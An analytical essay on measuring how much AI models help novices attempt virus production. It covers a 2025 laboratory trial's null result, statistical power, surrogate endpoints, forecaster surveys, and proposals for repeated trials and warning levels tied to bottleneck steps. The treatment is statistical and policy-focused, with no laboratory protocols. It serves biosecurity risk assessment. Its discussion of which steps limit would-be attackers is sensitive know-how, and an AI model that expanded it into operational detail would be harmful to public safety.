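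How a developer combines several attempts can change a result even more. On a set of questions about creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its best answers out of 30 tries averaged 0.81. Anthropic preferred the lower figure because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. But for its long virology tasks, Anthropic has reported the best of five attempts, which is a sensible way to estimate the most a model can do but a poor way to estimate what a novice would get from it.

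In July 2026, before the reviewers wrote, Anthropic explained that it may skip high-effort trials with people for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of risk. This is a reasonable use of limited effort, but it does not address the request for larger groups when the company does run a trial. It also requires Anthropic to know which models advance the frontier. For Opus 5, the automated tests could not settle that question, which was settled only by a project that one model finished and the other did not.

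## What a null result near zero can and cannot show

Suppose AI raises people's success rate at every step of a ten-step task from 50% to about 63%. Their chance of finishing the whole task then rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. In a trial the size of the 2025 laboratory trial, with 77 people using AI and 76 using only the internet, there would be about a 43% chance that nobody in either group would finish. Researchers would need more than 1,100 people in each group to detect the tenfold gain nine times out of ten.

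When success is very rare in every group, a test can hardly tell the groups apart. This is called a floor effect. Even if none of 77 people finishes a task, the true completion rate could be almost 4%. The 2025 trial was a little above the floor, with four completions in the AI group and five in the internet-only group. Its null result is therefore weak evidence on some questions and fairly strong evidence on others.

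### How the trial lost its power

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power. To work out how many people they needed, they assumed a success rate for each core task and assumed that people who passed cell culture would be more likely to produce the virus.

| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
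|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

When planning the study, Hong and colleagues assumed that AI would multiply success by about 1.1 in cell culture and 1.5 in each of the other two tasks. These gains would compound to more than double the completion rate. The team expected about 14 completions without AI and 31 with it. Cell culture went roughly as planned for the internet-only group, but cloning and virus production were much harder than they had assumed.

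Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion and 73% power to detect a tripling. These figures may be too high, because the researchers tested the result with Fisher's exact test, which is strict when counts are small. For that test, the power is roughly 24% and 59%. With five completions in the group without AI, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result, but if AI had doubled the odds, we would expect only nine or ten.

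So the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the 6.6% starting rate. Detecting one reliably would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times the trial's size.

### What the result still rules out

Power describes what a trial is likely to find before anyone sees the data. Once the results are in, we can also ask how well each possible effect would have predicted them. If each person in the AI group has a chance p of finishing, the chance that exactly four of 77 finish is

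1,353,275 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷³

where the first number counts the ways to choose four people from 77. Suppose for now that the internet-only group's true rate is exactly the 6.6% observed. If AI has no effect, p is also 6.6%, and the formula gives 17.6%. If AI doubles the odds, p is 12.3% and the chance of exactly four completions falls to 2.1%. "No effect" therefore predicts the result about eight times as well as a doubling does.

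However, five completions are too few to estimate the internet-only rate precisely. Perhaps the true rate was 3% and that group was lucky. The last column of the table allows for this by using, for each possible effect, the pair of true rates that best fits both groups.

| AI's effect on the odds | AI group's rate | Chance of exactly 4 completions | How many times better "no effect" fits, if the internet-only rate is 6.6% | How many times better, if that rate is uncertain |
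|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 17.6% | | |
| 1.5 times | 9.6% | 7.4% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Doubled | 12.3% | 2.1% | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Trebled | 17.4% | 0.1% | 168 | 6.1 |

Suppose AI either has no effect or triples the completion rate, and that the two seemed equally likely before the study. The result lowers the probability of a tripling to about 14% if the internet-only rate is uncertain, and to below 1% if that rate is 6.6%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. A tripling fits the result best if only about 3% of people can finish without AI, but the planners and most of the forecasters had expected that rate to be higher than 6.6%.

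The trial provides almost no evidence against a small benefit. Allowing for uncertainty in the internet-only rate, the results are only 1.5 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they raised the odds by 50%. Active Site concludes with "some confidence" that the models didn't have a large effect, which is about right if "large" means at least a threefold increase.

The result counts much more heavily against what people had predicted. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to finish. Four completions are about 230,000 times as likely if AI had no effect as they are at a 27% completion rate. But much of that gap arose because the tasks were harder for everyone than forecasters thought. The median forecast for the internet-only group was 12%, which implies that AI would multiply the odds of finishing by about 2.7. Four completions are about 70 times as likely with no effect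 as with an effect of that size if the internet-only rate is 6.6%, and about five times as likely if that rate is uncertain. Some forecasters had also expected much less than the median.

### The models in the trial

For the models people used in mid-2025, the trial limits absolute uplift better than relative uplift. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, far below the gain of nearly 22 points assumed in planning the trial. But the interval for the risk ratio extends just past 2.6, so the results are also compatible with a completion rate 2.6 times as high with AI. Even a gain of 6.9 points would mean nearly 70 extra completions among 1,000 people like these participants.

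These limits apply to the models as novices used them. People with more practice might have got more help from the same models, so the null result does not show that the models lacked the necessary knowledge.

### Later models

A single trial gives one point on a curve, so it cannot show how fast completion will rise. The 2025 result suggests where on the curve novices may have been. Under the simple product rule, halving the per-step failure rate would raise the AI group's completion rate from 5% to 23%, and halving it again would raise it to 48%. A group that starts at 0.01% would need two halvings to reach 10%.

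If the simple rule held, novices with AI in 2025 would already have been near the point where whole-task success starts to rise steeply. Their success may rise less steeply than the rule predicts, because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, and such clustering slows the rise. Some steps may also improve much less than others.

There are reasons to expect newer models to help more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled people in the cloning task. Hong and colleagues point to biology-specific tools that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, and expect people to get better at using AI. But nobody can infer from the 2025 completion rates how much more newer models will help, and correcting the AI's advice will not help with a step that people fail for other reasons.

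### Real attackers

The ready-made laboratory and separate tasks probably raised the trial's completion rates, while the limit of about 156 hours, with no study at home, probably lowered them. The effect of these conditions on uplift is harder to predict. For example, neither group could email an expert or post a question on a forum. Someone who can get human advice may gain less from AI, in which case the trial would overestimate uplift. But more time could raise both groups' completion rates from near zero and reveal a benefit that eight weeks was too short to show. In his post for METR, Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real-world effects.

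### How forecasters changed their estimates

Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute measured how much the trial changed people's views of the overall risk. They asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, in 2028. They defined a large outbreak as one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

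Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

This change was modest given that the result surprised most respondents, but it is defensible. Some human-caused outbreaks would be laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether novices can use a chatbot. Respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by the second survey, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

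Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet-only group finished, and to 1.3% if half the participants finished. Forecasters therefore expected risk to rise proportionally much less than novices' success in the laboratory. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to finish in a real repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

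Those predictions are far lower than compounding would produce if step success improved quickly. Under the product rule, the per-step failure rate has to fall by only about a quarter for whole-task success to rise from 5% to 11%. If the failure rate halved by the time of a repeat trial, about 18 of 77 people with AI would finish, compared with five under the forecasters' prediction for 2026. A single repeat trial could easily distinguish these two predictions.

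Experts may react more strongly to good test scores than to laboratory results. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey in which the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This fivefold increase is larger than the one Parry and colleagues found when respondents imagined a fivefold gain in the laboratory. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked different people about different scenarios. Still, a troubleshooting test is further from a real attack than completed laboratory work is, so on its own it should not change estimates more.

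### Choosing what to count

Researchers can escape the floor by counting something more common than full completion. The 2025 trial provides four ways to compare the groups.

| Measure | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | No sign of a benefit, but little power |
| Reaching each task's milestone | AI group ahead on three of four tasks | No difference statistically significant; lowest P value 0.084 |
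| How far each person got in each task | AI group tended to get further | 81% to 96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task |
| Time to success | Cell culture about six days faster with AI | P = 0.02 for cell culture; no clear difference for the core tasks together |

Measuring how far people got gives more statistical power than counting completions, because it distinguishes someone who stops at the fourth step from someone who never starts, while a count of completions records both as failures. Counting milestones gives intermediate power, but most milestones came late in their tasks, so reaching them was often rare too.

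Measuring time doesn't always avoid a floor effect. Hong and colleagues calculated the average number of days before success, counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole trial. In cell culture, the average was 33 days with AI and 39 without. For the three core tasks together, it was about 52 of a possible 53 days in both groups, because almost nobody finished.

More sensitive measures, such as partial progress, are also further from the outcome that matters. An incomplete virus harms no one, so a gain in partial progress is a concern only if it leads, now or later, to more completions. Partial progress is therefore a surrogate endpoint for completion, as is a graded plan.

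### When a surrogate endpoint misleads

A well-known drug trial shows how surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed these heartbeats in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice on survivors whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Of the 755 people who took encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

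The irregular heartbeats did predict death, and the drugs made these heartbeats less frequent. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, and they caused more deaths than they prevented. So even if a measure predicts an outcome well among untreated people, using it to judge a treatment can lead to the wrong conclusion.

Steps in a task have an advantage over irregular heartbeats as a proxy, because they are part of the outcome and nobody can complete the task without passing the required ones. But AI could improve people's performance on early steps without making them more likely to finish, and could even make them less likely to. It might get them through the early work without teaching them skills they need later, or give them a confident answer that lets them start sooner on an approach that won't work.

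A step measure can also measure the step itself inaccurately. In the cloning task, the original count of people who requested the correct materials was nearly twice the number who used a workable combination.

### How to validate a step measure

Researchers need to show that when AI produces a larger gain on the steps, it also produces a larger gain in completion. That takes results from many comparisons, such as several models tested on several harmless tasks. Showing that people who pass more steps are more likely to finish isn't enough. That is almost bound to be true, and it was also true that patients with fewer irregular heartbeats were more likely to live.

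The 2025 trial offers only four comparisons, and the milestone results don't match the completion results well. The AI group completed virus production more often despite having no lead at that task's milestone, and it completed cloning less often despite leading at the cloning milestone. The counts are so small that chance could explain these mismatches, so the trial neither validates nor discredits the milestones.

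A grader who doesn't know which participants had AI should score what people did rather than what they requested. Researchers could also use step results from one trial to predict completion in the next, and publish the prediction beforehand. If these predictions were accurate for several AI models, a gain on the steps would be a credible early warning even while completion was rare.

### Results that would count against the compounding argument

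Part of the compounding argument is arithmetic that no experiment could refute. If the success rate at every step rises among the people who reach that step, the completion rate must rise. The argument also claims that AI will improve all the required steps, including the hardest, and that the completion rate will then rise quickly. Those claims could turn out to be false.

Suppose people with AI complete a ten-step task about 6% of the time, which corresponds to a 75% success rate at each step. If the per-step rate rises by five percentage points between trials, the argument implies the following numbers of completions in a group of 77.

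| Trial | Success rate at each step | Predicted completion rate | Predicted completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 6% | 4 |
| Second | 80% | 11% | 8 |
| Third | 85% | 20% | 15 |
| Fourth | 90% | 35% | 27 |

Suppose instead that the number of people who got through each of the first nine steps rose with each trial, but the number who finished stayed at about four. That would be strong evidence against the argument as a forecast for real people. It could happen if AI mainly helped people who could not manage the final step. For example, 30 people might reach that step in the first trial and 50 in the last, with four finishing each time.

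A slow, even rise in completions would favor the gradual view over the predicted acceleration. If the four trials had four, six, eight and ten completions while the step scores kept improving, AI would be making people more capable, but at a steady rate.

Any such test should use a harmless task that a few per cent of people can already finish. If almost no one could finish it, a supporter of the argument could reasonably say that a null result was expected. Researchers should also ask supporters to say in advance how much the completion rate should rise.

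A more specific test would be to repeat the cloning task with a similar group and a newer model that leads nearly everyone to workable materials and methods. Based on the counts by Rodriguez and colleagues, we would expect about 25 people to finish, and that result would mean bad advice was a large part of the problem in 2025. If still only about 12 finished, hands-on skill would be a much more important bottleneck than we would infer from those counts.

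### Repeating the trial every six months

A laboratory trial takes many weeks to run, even after the organisers have set it up, but a developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti therefore proposes holding trials about every six months, on a schedule separate from releases, with several models tested together. The results would be used to check whether faster tests, which developers can run on every model, are measuring the right thing.

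This would mean releasing some models before anyone knew their effect in the laboratory. Righetti accepts this only if the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. His proposal doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, since the developer can't take it back. He also wants developers to build safeguards in advance, because safeguards may take months to develop and test.

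Cost is a smaller objection to trials than it may seem. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is cheap. He suggests that organisers could keep recruiting new participants as models came out if policymakers ever needed continuous evidence.

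A more serious difficulty is that a trial of this size can easily miss a small gain. A repeat with the same number of people would have about an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gain that Righetti gives as an example. But if the forecasters are right that 11% of people with AI will finish in 2030, and the internet-only rate stays at 6.6%, the same trial would detect that difference less than a quarter of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 500 people in each group. A series of small trials could therefore keep producing null results even as the AI group's completion rate doubled.

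Combining the internet-only groups from several trials would partly solve this. If researchers kept the tasks and recruitment the same, they would gradually learn how often novices finish without AI, which was the main uncertainty in interpreting the 2025 result. They would still need a new internet-only group each time, because online resources change and recruits increasingly have experience with AI. Stating beforehand what increase would be worrying would also help, because the 2025 results, for example, rule out a ten-point gain but not a five-point one.

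Slow publication is another limit, since the 2025 results came out about six months after the trial ended. Trials with novices also don't test expert teams, whom AI may help sooner than novices. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

### Warning levels for bottleneck steps

Developers could also act on partial evidence by setting warning levels below their main danger thresholds. When a threshold refers to a complete weapon, a developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed it, and nobody can ethically test that process. One missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that the model hasn't. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons but added protections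 as a precaution, though no rule set in advance required them.

Before testing, the developer would instead set a warning level at which it must tighten safeguards. For example, the level could be reached when most novices with AI can get past a particular obstacle in a harmless version of the task, or when experts rarely need to correct the model's advice. Outsiders could then see whether the developer kept its commitment.

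The compounding argument suggests that a warning should depend mainly on the hardest remaining step, not on the average score, because improving that step can raise overall success from under 5% to 90% when the other steps are already reliable. Developers would also have to choose only a few steps. If they tested 22 independent steps and treated any statistically significant gain as a warning, they would get at least one false alarm about two-thirds of the time when AI made no difference. Steps in a real task are linked, so the exact figure would differ, but testing many steps would still raise the chance of a false alarm.

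One objection to a warning level is that it relies on a surrogate nobody has validated. If progress on the chosen step doesn't lead to more completions of the whole task, the developer will restrict useful biology research for nothing. The bottleneck may also differ between experts and novices, or change when a new model comes out, so a developer that keeps tracking the old bottleneck could miss the danger.

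False alarms are easier to tolerate if the response is proportionate. After a first warning, developers could run a larger trial or monitor more closely, and tighten access only if further evidence supports it. They would also need to decide how much to publish, because a detailed public list of the steps that still stop people could show an attacker where to seek help. They could share the details with independent reviewers and publish only the results and what they did in response.
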